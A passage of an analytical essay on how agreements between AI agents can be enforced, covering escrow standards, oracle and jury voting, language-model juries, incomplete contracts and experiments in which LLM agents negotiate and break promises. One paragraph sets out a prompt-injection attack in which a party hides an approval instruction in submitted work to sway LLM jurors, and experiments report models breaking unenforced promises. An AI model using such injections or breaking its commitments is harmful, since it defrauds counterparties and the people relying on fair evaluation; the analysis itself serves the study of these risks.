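Large validators also have lower costs per unit of stake. Running the software and checking a block costs about the same for a stake of 10,000 as for a stake of 1 million. If that cost is 500 a year and the annual reward is 5 percent of the stake, the small validator breaks even while the large one keeps 99 percent of its reward. Mamageishvili and Felten note that an owner can also register several validators and check each block only once for all of them.

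According to Budish, an attacker with more than a third of Ethereum's stake could stop transactions for a significant period. The attack would leave no proof of wrongdoing, because silent validators might just have lost their connection. Ethereum therefore penalises silence slowly, and Budish calculates that a one-day stoppage would cost only 0.09 percent of the honest validators' total stake. With two thirds of the stake, an attacker could control the record. The largest staking entity on Ethereum held 23.9 percent, according to a 2025 paper, which is less than ten percentage points short of what it would need to halt the chain alone.

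One advantage of concentration is that a few large validators have less opportunity to leave checking to one another. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend as few validators as possible for this reason. But their model leaves out the risk of collusion, which is easier when there are few validators.

The parties to a job could appoint one competent evaluator and pay for one evaluation, which avoids both the cost of large stakes and the need for many people to repeat the same check. But the evaluator then has a reason to please whoever appoints it. If clients make the choice, for instance, an evaluator that often sides with clients gets more work. To try to prevent this, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes an economy of AI agents that separates those who write the rules, those who do the work and those who judge it. A judicial body run through smart contracts would settle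 disputes. A levy on agents' jobs could fund that body, but someone would still have to choose its members.

A lottery prevents anyone from picking a friendly judge, as long as nobody can manipulate the draw or fill the list of candidates with fake accounts. TrueBit draws the agent for each task by lot, and Lee's contract draws the validator for each test. Lee acknowledges that proposers may be able to influence the blockchain data behind the draw, but argues that the test still works if they do. To guard against fake accounts, the organisers can weight the lottery by stake, which favours the rich again, or admit only certified owners, which gives power to whoever certifies them.

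A larger panel is harder for a minority owner to control, but it costs more. If one owner controls a quarter of the stake and the contract draws five judges in proportion to stake, that owner has a majority on about one panel in ten. On a panel of 101, this would happen less than once in a million draws. Every judge has to examine the case, so at 0.1 units per check, a panel of five costs 0.5 units and a panel of 101 costs 10.1, which is more than the 6 units that D gains by defecting.

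## How does the code find out who defected?

Some offences, such as a validator signing two conflicting blocks, leave their own proof and need no judges. eth2book's *Slashing*, part of a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that the software slashes validators only for breaking a few very specific rules. The penalty is light for an isolated offence and severe when many validators offend within a short time, as they would in a coordinated attack. The validator that puts the evidence into a block receives a reward, so it gains by reporting the offence.

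Most broken agreements leave no such trace. If D sells B a market study full of invented figures, D's signature on the file proves that D sent it, but not that the figures are false. The contract can't look up the figures online, because all the computers that run it must reach the same result, and a website may give different answers to computers that query it at different times. The contract has to rely on an outside source, called an oracle, to report the facts, and it will enforce a false report as strictly as a true one. This weakness is known as the oracle problem.

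To check a share price or a football score, the contract can combine reports from several data services. This is still risky. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that financial services built on smart contracts lost over 400 million dollars in 41 oracle attacks in 2022. No data service reports whether a market study is any good, so someone has to read the study to judge it.

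### One job under ERC-8183

ERC-8183, an escrow standard for agents, gives this task to an evaluator. Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, announced the standard on 9 March 2026 (The Merkle, 2026). The specification, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in late November. Suppose B hires D to write a study for 10 units. Writing it costs D 7 units, and an honest study is worth 14 to B.

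1. B creates a job on the contract, with a description, a deadline, a provider (D) and an evaluator.
2. B and D agree on the price, and B sends 10 units to the contract. B cannot take them back on its own before the deadline.
3. D writes the study and submits a short reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint. The contract does not receive the study itself.
4. The evaluator either marks the job as completed, in which case the contract pays D, or rejects it, in which case the contract refunds B.
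5. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund to B.

The evaluator alone decides whether D has done the work. It can be an outside agent, a smart contract that checks a proof, or B itself. If B is the evaluator, it can read the study, reject it and keep both the study and the 10 units. An outside evaluator that does nothing has the same effect. The standard's sample code also gives evaluators a reason to approve bad work, because it pays their fee only on completion. With a fee of 5 percent, the evaluator earns 0.5 units by approving the study and nothing by rejecting it.

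Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide as it likes, and recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Their standard has no appeal process. It also doesn't require a deposit from D, so D can send worthless studies to many clients and lose little more than transaction fees when evaluators reject them.

Developers raised similar points in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*. Some objected that the proposal was ordinary escrow with "agentic" in its title. One developer who had run a comparable system since December 2025 wrote that the evaluator "is where the real complexity lives".

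### What is running and what is planned

People can already use this kind of escrow with real money. docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0*, the documentation of a software kit for the standard, lists a contract on the Monad blockchain's main network. Evaluators are less developed. In May 2026, a developer of an outside evaluator service wrote in the *ERC-8183* discussion that the service was still on a test network, required no stake for now and was heading for an audit.

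Several companies want to add a court. GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators run AI models, so its contracts can contain terms in ordinary language. The validators assess a case independently, and the majority decides. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* says anyone who posts a bond can appeal, which sends the case to further validators. According to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, GenLayer is contributing dispute-resolution infrastructure to the crypto exchange OKX's marketplace.

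On 10 July 2026, the GenLayer Foundation and its partners, 27 companies in all, launched the Internet Court. The Sociable (2026), which disclosed that its article included a client of a related company, described it as a standard that connects existing systems for identity, payment and escrow, including ERC-8183. Disputes can go to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. An early version, which Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) listed in March, ran on a test network. The contract settled at once if the parties agreed; otherwise, an AI jury could find for either party or return "undetermined". Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* reported in July that the court was in limited use. Its founders aimed it at disputes too small to justify a lawyer, and suggested that a ruling might eventually cost a few cents.

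Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the payments company Circle, described a similar project for the company's Arc blockchain in an interview published on 17 October 2026. AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators, and staking would provide security. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that Allaire did not present the project as an available service.

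These announcements are weak evidence of how often such courts reach the right verdict. Prediction markets, where people bet on public events and an oracle decides who won, provide better evidence.

### Juries that reward agreement

Kleros draws jurors by lot from people who have staked its token. It pays jurors who vote with the majority, partly from the stakes of those who don't. UMA opens the vote to everyone who has staked its token, and also fines voters on the losing side. Both systems judge a vote by whether it agrees with the other votes, because they can't check it against the truth.

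As in the digital court, a juror that expects the others to vote honestly does best to vote honestly too, but unanimous lying is also an equilibrium. The truth has the advantage that jurors can all arrive at it without ever having spoken to one another. Economists call such a natural meeting point a Schelling point. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, says that these votes often work because the truth is an obvious Schelling point.

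The correct verdict is not always the one that jurors expect each other to choose. If only a specialist would notice that D's figures are invented, a specialist on the jury who expects the others to miss this does better to vote that the study is fine. Jurors can also coordinate on past verdicts. Suppose that a juror earns 1 unit for voting with the majority and loses 1 otherwise, that reading a study costs 0.1 units, and that 95 percent of disputes end in the client's favour. A juror who always votes for the client without reading the studies earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 units on average, as much as one who reads every study and always votes with the majority. Above 95 percent, the juror who doesn't read earns more.

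A large token holder can also give voters an answer to converge on. *SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if such a holder visibly backs the wrong answer early. UMA tries to prevent this by having voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, but it can't stop a holder from announcing its choice.

### The mineral deal vote

The prediction market Polymarket uses UMA to settle bets. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period, between two hours and two days, the contract accepts it. According to Kota, about 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed. Token holders vote on those, which takes another two to four days.

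In March 2025, UMA had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million worth of positions. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agreement qualified, but that someone proposed "Yes" and it won after a challenge. The contract therefore paid the people who had bet on the wrong answer.

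Voters can profit from such a result. Once the truth becomes clear, bets on the losing side trade for almost nothing. Someone who buys them at 5 cents each and then gets the vote to go to that side collects a dollar for each. This takes a lot of voting power, but a few accounts have it. *SoK* found in 2025 that the five largest accounts held 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and the thirteen largest held more than 65 percent, which is enough to decide an outcome.

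Token holders have some reason to vote honestly, because the token should lose value if they don't. Liu and colleagues object that this loss doesn't grow with the gain from rigging a particular market and doesn't compensate the victims. They propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate the victims. The system would accept a case for voting only if controlling the vote required a stake at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. This would make rigging unprofitable, but everyone would have to trust the reviewer.

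A dispute over the Ukrainian president's clothes arose instead from the meaning of a contract's words. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over 200 million dollars in trading volume on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The traders knew what he had worn but disagreed about whether it was a suit. The token holders decided that it was not, but more honest jurors might have been just as divided as the traders.

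Most cases are much easier. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that in one group of Polymarket contracts, the first proposed answer matched the final result in more than 99.7 percent of settled cases in each month from September to November 2025. A match doesn't show that the answer was true, though. The false "Yes" in the mineral deal market would count as a match if it was the first proposal.

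Human juries are also expensive for small jobs. Liu and colleagues ran simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data. Assuming a middling cost of checking, 99 percent of the markets their system accepted needed rewards of at most about 120 dollars to attract enough voters. That is affordable for a market worth millions, but not for a study that costs 10 dollars.

### When accusing pays

A court hears a case only if someone brings it. The digital court burns its fines so that its judges don't profit from convictions, but an accuser who is not a judge could still receive the money. The court might convict 90 percent of defectors and 10 percent of honest agents. If A receives D's deposit, 7.5 units as before, whenever the court convicts D, A gains 0.75 units on average by accusing an honest D.

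The usual remedy is to make accusers risk money too. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), for instance, both the agent that does the work and the one that challenges it post a bond. If A loses its bond whenever the court acquits D, a false accusation loses money on average as soon as

0.9 × bond > 0.1 × 7.5,

which means a bond of more than 0.83 units. A true accusation still earns more than 6. But an agent that cannot afford the bond cannot accuse anyone, however badly it has fared.

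Even if D has posted a bond, it can report itself under a second name and recover its own deposit if it is the first to report. The same trick threatened TrueBit's jackpots. To deter D, the contract must therefore destroy part of the deposit or send it somewhere D can't reach. If accusers receive half, the deposit must be twice as large for D to lose the same amount after reporting itself.

Destroying the whole deposit removes the profit from false accusations, but it brings back the puzzle of costly punishment, because A now pays a fee and gathers evidence for no reward. False accusations can also still serve other purposes. A competitor may be willing to lose a small bond for a chance to ruin D. An extortionist can demand money for keeping quiet, and an honest D that would lose an average of 0.75 units from a false accusation gains by paying anything less.

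### An escrow with two deposits

Some escrows try to do without a judge by making both sides lose money if they disagree. Suppose B sends the contract the price of 10 units plus a deposit of 10, and D also deposits 10. When B confirms that it has received the study, the contract pays D the price and returns both deposits. If B never confirms, the contract destroys all 30 units.

| | B confirms | B refuses |
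|---|---|---|
| D delivers the study | B gains 4, D gains 3 | B loses 6, D loses 17 |
| D delivers nothing | B loses 10, D gains 10 | B loses 20, D loses 10 |

Refusing to confirm costs B 10 units whether D delivered an honest study or nothing, so a buyer that cares only about money confirms in both cases. D can foresee this, so it delivers nothing and gains 10 units instead of 3. The deposits deter D only if B is willing to give up 10 units to punish it, which is still costly punishment and costs more than before.

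If B posted no deposit, refusing to confirm would cost it nothing, so its threat to punish a cheat would be easier to believe. But B could also threaten an honest D. After receiving the study, B could privately demand 5 units back in exchange for confirming, and D would pay rather than lose its deposit and the price.

A court makes the two deposits useful. Suppose that B can either confirm or complain, and that the contract destroys the deposit of whichever side loses the case. If B wins, it also gets its 10 units back. Let e be the probability that the court gets a case wrong. By complaining about an honest study, B has a chance e of saving the price and a chance 1 − e of losing its deposit, so false complaints don't pay if

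B's deposit > 10 × e/(1 − e).

D gains 3 by delivering. If it delivers nothing and B complains, D collects 10 with probability e and otherwise loses its deposit. The table shows the smallest deposits that keep both sides honest.

| Court's accuracy | B's deposit must exceed | D's deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 1.7 |

D needs no deposit if the court is accurate, because the price already in escrow is enough incentive. With an inaccurate court, both sides need deposits, but a very large deposit can deter honest complaints. At 60 percent accuracy, if B's deposit is above 15 units, a cheated B does better to confirm and lose the price than to complain and risk losing the case.

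### When the jurors are language models

A jury of language models could make courts cheap enough for small jobs. The case for such juries rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which GenLayer cites in its documentation. If jurors are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than a single juror. For example, if three jurors are each right 82 percent of the time, their majority is right 91 percent of the time.

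Kota tested this on 1,189 questions that staff at the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same search results for each question and asked them what had happened.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate among the three models | about 76% |

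Each model was more accurate alone than the three were in debate. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would therefore have been right at least about 88 percent of the time. Voting actually got only about 12 more questions right than the best model alone. The models' mistakes were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.69. Debate lowered accuracy because confidently wrong models talked others out of correct answers.

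These were fairly weak models, but stronger ones also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which Jev, a specialised judging model, had confidently given the wrong answer. A jury of three higher-tier language models, taking the median of their verdicts, repeated the mistake in 82 of 83 cases. None of the median juries tested clearly outperformed its best member.

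More jurors would not help much. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical correlation between language-model judges, and notes that their training texts overlap. If n equally noisy judges have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error to a fraction

(1 + (n − 1) × r)/n

of what it is for one judge. At r = 0.5, this fraction never falls below one half, which two independent judges would achieve. An appeal to a larger jury of similar models is therefore likely to confirm a shared mistake.

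A party can also try to manipulate the jurors, for instance by hiding an instruction to approve the work inside the study. GenLayer, describing its own system, argues that validators are impossible to target because they are chosen at random, and that an attack is much less likely to work on several different models at once. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of working on each of five jurors. It wins over a majority 16 percent of the time if the outcomes are independent, and 30 percent of the time if all five react alike. If the jurors run publicly available models, D can do better still without knowing which validators will be chosen. It can test different wordings in private and submit only one that works on most of the models.

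Wen and colleagues report more encouraging figures. They asked five models with web access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket cases using information from before UMA's decisions. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.6 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 78.4 percent. But the test treats UMA's votes as correct, so a model that repeated one of UMA's mistakes would be marked correct. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three attempts in 96 percent of cases, but those answers could still be wrong.

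*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests three ways to deal with the remaining errors: use AI only for small sums, give people time to challenge its verdicts, or let it pass uncertain cases to humans. Kota's results support the last option. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47 percent of questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. This implies that the weighted vote was right only about 71 percent of the time on the other questions. A small test that one evaluator developer reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion is consistent with this. Three newer models disagreed on only one of 50 clear cases but on ten of 50 borderline ones, which the developer had written.

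Disputes between agents probably resemble the harder half of Kota's questions, because parties have little reason to argue about a clear case. If so, a jury's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how large agents' deposits need to be. At 83 percent accuracy, B's deposit in the escrow would need to exceed about 2 units to deter false complaints, but at 71 percent it would need to exceed 4. The alternative is to send these cases to human arbitrators, whose fee could easily exceed the 10 units in dispute.

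## What can contracts not cover, and what do experiments with AI agents show?

Even a court that never made mistakes could enforce only a contract's terms, which may leave out what matters most. Economists call a contract incomplete if its terms cannot distinguish between situations that call for different conduct. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that selfish AI agents bound only by such contracts will fall short of what they could achieve together.

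Their example is a software project that two firms leave to their AI agents. Each agent can put in high effort, put in low effort, or contribute nothing while its firm still uses the result. A contract can rule out contributing nothing, because anyone can check whether an agent delivered any code. But it cannot enforce high effort when careless work looks the same as careful work.

Suppose low effort costs a firm 3 units and is worth 2 to each firm, while high effort costs 9 and is worth 6 to each. The table shows what a firm gains.

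| Own agent's effort | Other agent: none | Other agent: low | Other agent: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Low | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| High | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Without a contract, both agents do nothing and the firms gain nothing. If each firm forfeits a deposit of 1.5 units when its agent delivers no code, low effort becomes the best choice and each firm gains 1. Each would gain 3 if both agents made a high effort, but either firm could then gain 2 more by switching to low effort, which the contract cannot detect. A larger deposit would not solve this, but if the contract could detect effort, any deposit above 3 units would secure high effort from both.

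### When does a gap remain under every contract?

Huang and colleagues sort all possible situations into cells, each containing situations that a contract cannot distinguish. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation in it. For example, a software update may be ready for release or may contain a flaw that calls for another week of testing. If the contract cannot refer to the flaw, a rule to release at once or to test for another week will be wrong in one of the two cases.

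An incontractible cell does not always cause a loss. If the agents can see the flaw and each firm gains by having it fixed, they will fix it without a rule. Huang and colleagues therefore add an assumption that they call strict incontractibility. Whatever contract the parties choose, there must be some chance of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. They then prove that

E[W* − W(M)] > 0,

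where M is the contract, W* is the total payoff in the best outcome, W(M) is the highest total payoff in any equilibrium under M, and E is the average over all situations. The same holds for fines, rewards, recommendations and any other mechanism that relies on the same limited information.

The proof is short because the assumption does most of the work. Selfish agents lose something wherever the best outcome is not an equilibrium, and they cannot make up for it elsewhere, since no equilibrium beats the best outcome. The theorem is therefore only as strong as the reasons for believing the assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in strict dilemmas, where defecting always pays, under either of these conditions:

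- **Defection leaves no trace.** If the evidence is exactly the same after cooperation and defection, the contract pays the same in both cases and the temptation to defect remains. In the software project, low effort gains 2 units whatever the deposit.
- **Penalties are too small.** An agent that owns 10 units can lose at most 10, which does not deter a defection that gains 15.

The software project fits the first condition, although it is not an incontractible cell by the paper's definition. High effort is best in every situation, but the contract cannot verify it.

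Huang and colleagues concede that their result fails if contracts are complete, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They consider complete contracts unrealistic, but the exception for payments matters because careless work usually leaves some trace. Suppose an audit fails careful work 10 percent of the time and careless work 30 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for Qazi's audits, a deposit deters low effort if it exceeds 2/(0.3 − 0.1) = 10 units. A careful agent then loses 1 unit on average to false convictions and still gains 2, compared with 1 if both agents put in low effort.

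If careless work fails only 20 percent of the time, the deposit must exceed 20 units, and a careful agent loses more than 2 units on average. If the contract destroys forfeited deposits, the firms would do better to accept low effort. Weak evidence can therefore make a contract cost more than it is worth, even where the theorem does not apply.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that if agents can offer one another contracts from a rich enough set, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total payoff. This looks like the opposite of the other theorem's result, but the two are compatible because *Get It in Writing* assumes that contracts can depend on everything the agents do and can transfer as much as an agent could earn over the whole game.

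Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector and a lone cooperator now each lose 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players accept the contract because without it they would defect and lose 2 each.

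In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole questioned the importance of incomplete contracts. They argued that parties who cannot describe future situations may still be able to forecast the payoffs, and can write a contract about those instead. Their argument assumes the parties can commit not to renegotiate later. Huang and colleagues note that other economists have disputed this assumption. A smart contract that nobody can change would make this commitment easier, although the parties could still sign another contract that offsets the first.

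### Models with something to hide

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Two copies of the same model played a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt once. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, but risky otherwise. Each game came with a story, such as two companies deciding how strictly to guard their AI services against fraud. In the versions with hidden effort, each player also chose between high and low effort, and contracts could not refer to that choice.

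Some pairs had no contract. Others negotiated an agreement in ordinary language, knowing that nobody would enforce it. For the remaining pairs, a separate model turned the agreement into a program that could fine players, move points between them or replace a forbidden action. This enforcement was automatic and cost the players nothing, so the experiment tests what contracts can cover, not who would pay to enforce them.

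The researchers told some players to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest no such goal. The table shows how often players reached the highest possible total payoff when effort was hidden, averaged over the five models.

| Game and contract | Selfish goal | No set goal | Group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
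| Prisoner's Dilemma, code | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, code | 32% | 82% | 98% |

The code contracts worked on the behaviour they covered. Selfish players under these contracts cooperated 82 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98 percent in the Stag Hunt, but often held back effort. In the versions without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded players under code contracts was only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

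The table makes the loss from hidden effort look larger than it was, because it counts every outcome below the maximum as a complete failure. In one game built to the paper's formula, these are the payoffs that remain once a contract has banned defection:

| Own effort | Other player: high | Other player: low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 7 |
| Low | 12 | 6 |

If one player works hard and the other does not, they earn 19 in total instead of 20, and neither gains by switching. Selfish players could come within 5 percent of the maximum if they could agree on who does the hard work. Without an agreement, each might work hard a third of the time, which is also an equilibrium and gives an average total of 16. In the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish players under code contracts earned 63 percent as much as group-minded players without contracts. In the Stag Hunt, they earned 87 percent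 as much.

The group-minded players were told to maximise the total, so their near-perfect scores mostly show that models follow instructions. The players without a set goal are more informative. In ordinary games without contracts or hidden effort, four of the five models, all except GPT-4o, played as if they cared only about their own payoff. Yet with an unenforced agreement, the models usually reached the best outcome, which required high effort that the agreement could not mention. A sample prompt in the paper included an instruction to honour the commitment, which may partly explain this result.

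In a smaller test with Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers changed only what they told the players about the contract. Players broke it 4 percent of the time when they expected enforcement and 27 percent of the time when they did not.

### How well do models write contracts?

GovSim simulates a shared resource, in this case a lake where five AI agents fish. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if the stock drops below 5 tons. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month for a year, 600 tons in all, without depleting the lake. Huang and colleagues let the agents vote on rules, which took effect if three of the five agreed. Under a code contract, a program applied the rule automatically, for instance by reducing catches above an agreed limit.

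The researchers ran 900 simulations, varying how many of the five agents aimed to maximise the group's catch. Changing all five from selfish to group-minded raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Code contracts lowered it by about 28 tons when the fish reproduced at a fixed rate, and had no clear effect when the rate was random.

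A limit of 10 tons each would have been a complete contract at the fixed rate, so incompleteness cannot explain the poor result there. The models wrote limits that were far too strict. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member only 1.5 tons whenever the stock was below 75 tons. With 70 tons in the lake, they could have taken 4 tons each and still found it full the next month. Agents also kept emergency rules after the emergency had passed, renegotiating in only 12 percent of the rounds in which the rule was provably wasteful. The agents gave up nothing to enforce these rules, because code did it, but the badly written rules reduced their catch.

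*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares binding contracts written in code with binding contracts written in ordinary language. In its experiments, two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player starts with chips of only one main colour, so it often needs the other's help. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. Without contracts, the six models failed to keep an average of 32 percent of their promises, with rates from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3 30B.

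Before moving, players could also agree on which squares each would pay for. In one version, a program made the agreed payments. In the other, a language model judge reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. Neither version charged the players for enforcement.

| | No contract | Code | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finish, all boards | 60% | 79% | 57% |
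| Both finish, boards where each needs the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Share of the highest possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 75% |

The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its mistakes do not explain the poor results in the last column. On boards where each player needed the other, contracts in code and in ordinary language both covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the players needed help with four. The players had to arrange the rest during play, but they were more likely to treat a contract as sufficient when it was in ordinary language. They proposed 3.0 deals per game for the remaining squares under code contracts but only 1.4 under ordinary-language contracts. When they turned down a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason in 94 percent of cases under ordinary language and 74 percent under code.

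On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Only 6 percent of these boards ended with both players scoring higher than they could have alone. The stronger player therefore had little reason to sign, much like an agent that earns more outside a public goods contract. Christoffersen and colleagues describe a theoretical equilibrium with a similar imbalance, in which the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain and the others end up no better off than without one.

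Christoffersen and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and agents can agree that one will give the other some of its reward for cleaning it. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents did about as well as, or better than, a single program controlling all of them. The contract changed their rewards directly, so no agent could break it, and none had to give up reward to enforce it. The results show that agents can learn to use contracts, but the experiments leave out the problem of costly punishment.

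### When punishing costs the punisher

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, did make agents pay to punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game modelled on a 2006 experiment with people. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experiment added 60 percent to each group's contributions, as in the four-agent game.

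In the group with sanctions, a member could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give that member 1. Members had a separate allowance of 20 tokens for this and kept whatever they did not spend, so punishing still cost them tokens. Agents received new identifiers every round, which made it hard to build a reputation or take revenge. The table compares some of the models with the people in the earlier experiment.

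| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o nearly always chose the group with sanctions, but they rewarded far more than they punished. Their high contributions are therefore weak evidence that models will bear the cost of punishing defectors. The o3-mini agents at the highest reasoning setting punished more often, but this greatly reduced their earnings. They averaged 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

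Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are worse at cooperating. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 12.6 at the highest, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. Newer results from Huang and colleagues, a team that shares two researchers with the first study, partly support the conclusion. GPT-4o, the only model they tested without built-in reasoning, cooperated in 75 percent of ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas without a contract or a set goal, while the others mostly played selfishly. Huang and colleagues did not let players pay to punish, so their study cannot show whether newer models would do so.

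### Would concern for others close the gap?

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should make AI agents prosocial, meaning that they value other agents' payoffs as well as their own. In the software project, switching from low to high effort lowers a firm's net payoff by 2 units and raises the other firm's by 4. An agent that valued the other firm's gains more than half as much as its own firm's would therefore work hard, even though no contract could detect its effort.

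Selfish agents can exploit this concern. The table shows what a firm gains with each type of agent if a contract rules out contributing nothing.

| | Against a prosocial agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial agent | 3 | −1 |
| Selfish agent | 5 | 1 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish agent obeys the contract but leaves others to make the effort that no contract can require, much like a second-order free rider. The contract does limit the damage, because without it the selfish agent would contribute nothing and the prosocial agent's firm would lose 3 units instead of 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in larger groups a single selfish agent can cause a collapse. In the lake, if four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 60, no fish are left.

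They suggest that agents could check one another's code for prosociality before agreeing to cooperate. Suppose the check pairs agents with their own type in a fraction s of encounters and the other pairings are random. With the payoffs in the table, prosocial agents then earn more than selfish ones only if s is above one half. Huang and colleagues created prosocial agents by adding a sentence to the prompt, which is easy to inspect. But the sentence does not guarantee prosocial behaviour, because an owner could train the underlying model to ignore it.

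Owners may also object to prosocial agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that people would not want an agent to give away their money for the greater good or accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. Prosocial agents can serve their owners' interests, since each firm in the software project gains 3 units instead of 1 if both use them. But either firm gains even more if only the other uses one.

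Owners might more readily accept an agent that keeps the spirit of its agreements but doesn't care about other agents in general. The models with no set goal often behaved this way under unenforced agreements. In the software project, such an agent would work hard once the firms had agreed on high effort. An agent that promised high effort and delivered low could still exploit it, gaining 2 units and leaving no evidence.

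## Can agents use contracts to threaten and collude?

Even a contract without gaps can do harm, because code carries out a threat or a price-fixing agreement as reliably as a promise to cooperate.

### A threat that costs nothing to make

Suppose D holds a coin worth 1 unit and can give it to A or keep it. If D keeps it, A can accept this or destroy property worth 100 units to each of them. The game can end in three ways:

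- D gives A the coin. A gains 1 and D gains 0.
- D keeps the coin, and then A chooses:
  - A accepts this. A gains 0 and D gains 1.
  - A destroys the property. Each loses 100.

A would gain nothing by destroying the property, so D can ignore A's threat to do so and keep the coin. But suppose A first deploys a smart contract that will destroy the property unless D hands over the coin. A can no longer change its mind, so D does better to hand it over. A gets the coin, and the contract destroys nothing.

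*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls this a side contract, a further contract that a player deploys to bind its own behaviour in an existing game. The coin game is a milder version of the paper's example, in which A threatens nuclear annihilation. A's threat is believable, like an automatic fine for defecting, because nobody has to decide afterwards to bear the cost of carrying it out. Normally, A's reluctance to bear that cost would have protected D.

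A smart contract can bind A directly only if the contract controls the harmful act. Otherwise, A has to lock up a deposit that it loses if it fails to carry out the threat. To convince D that it would sacrifice 100 units to carry out the threat, A needs a deposit of more than 100 and an oracle that reports what A did. Poor agents can't fund such a deposit, but a rich one gets its deposit back whenever the victim pays.

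### Contracts as moves in the game

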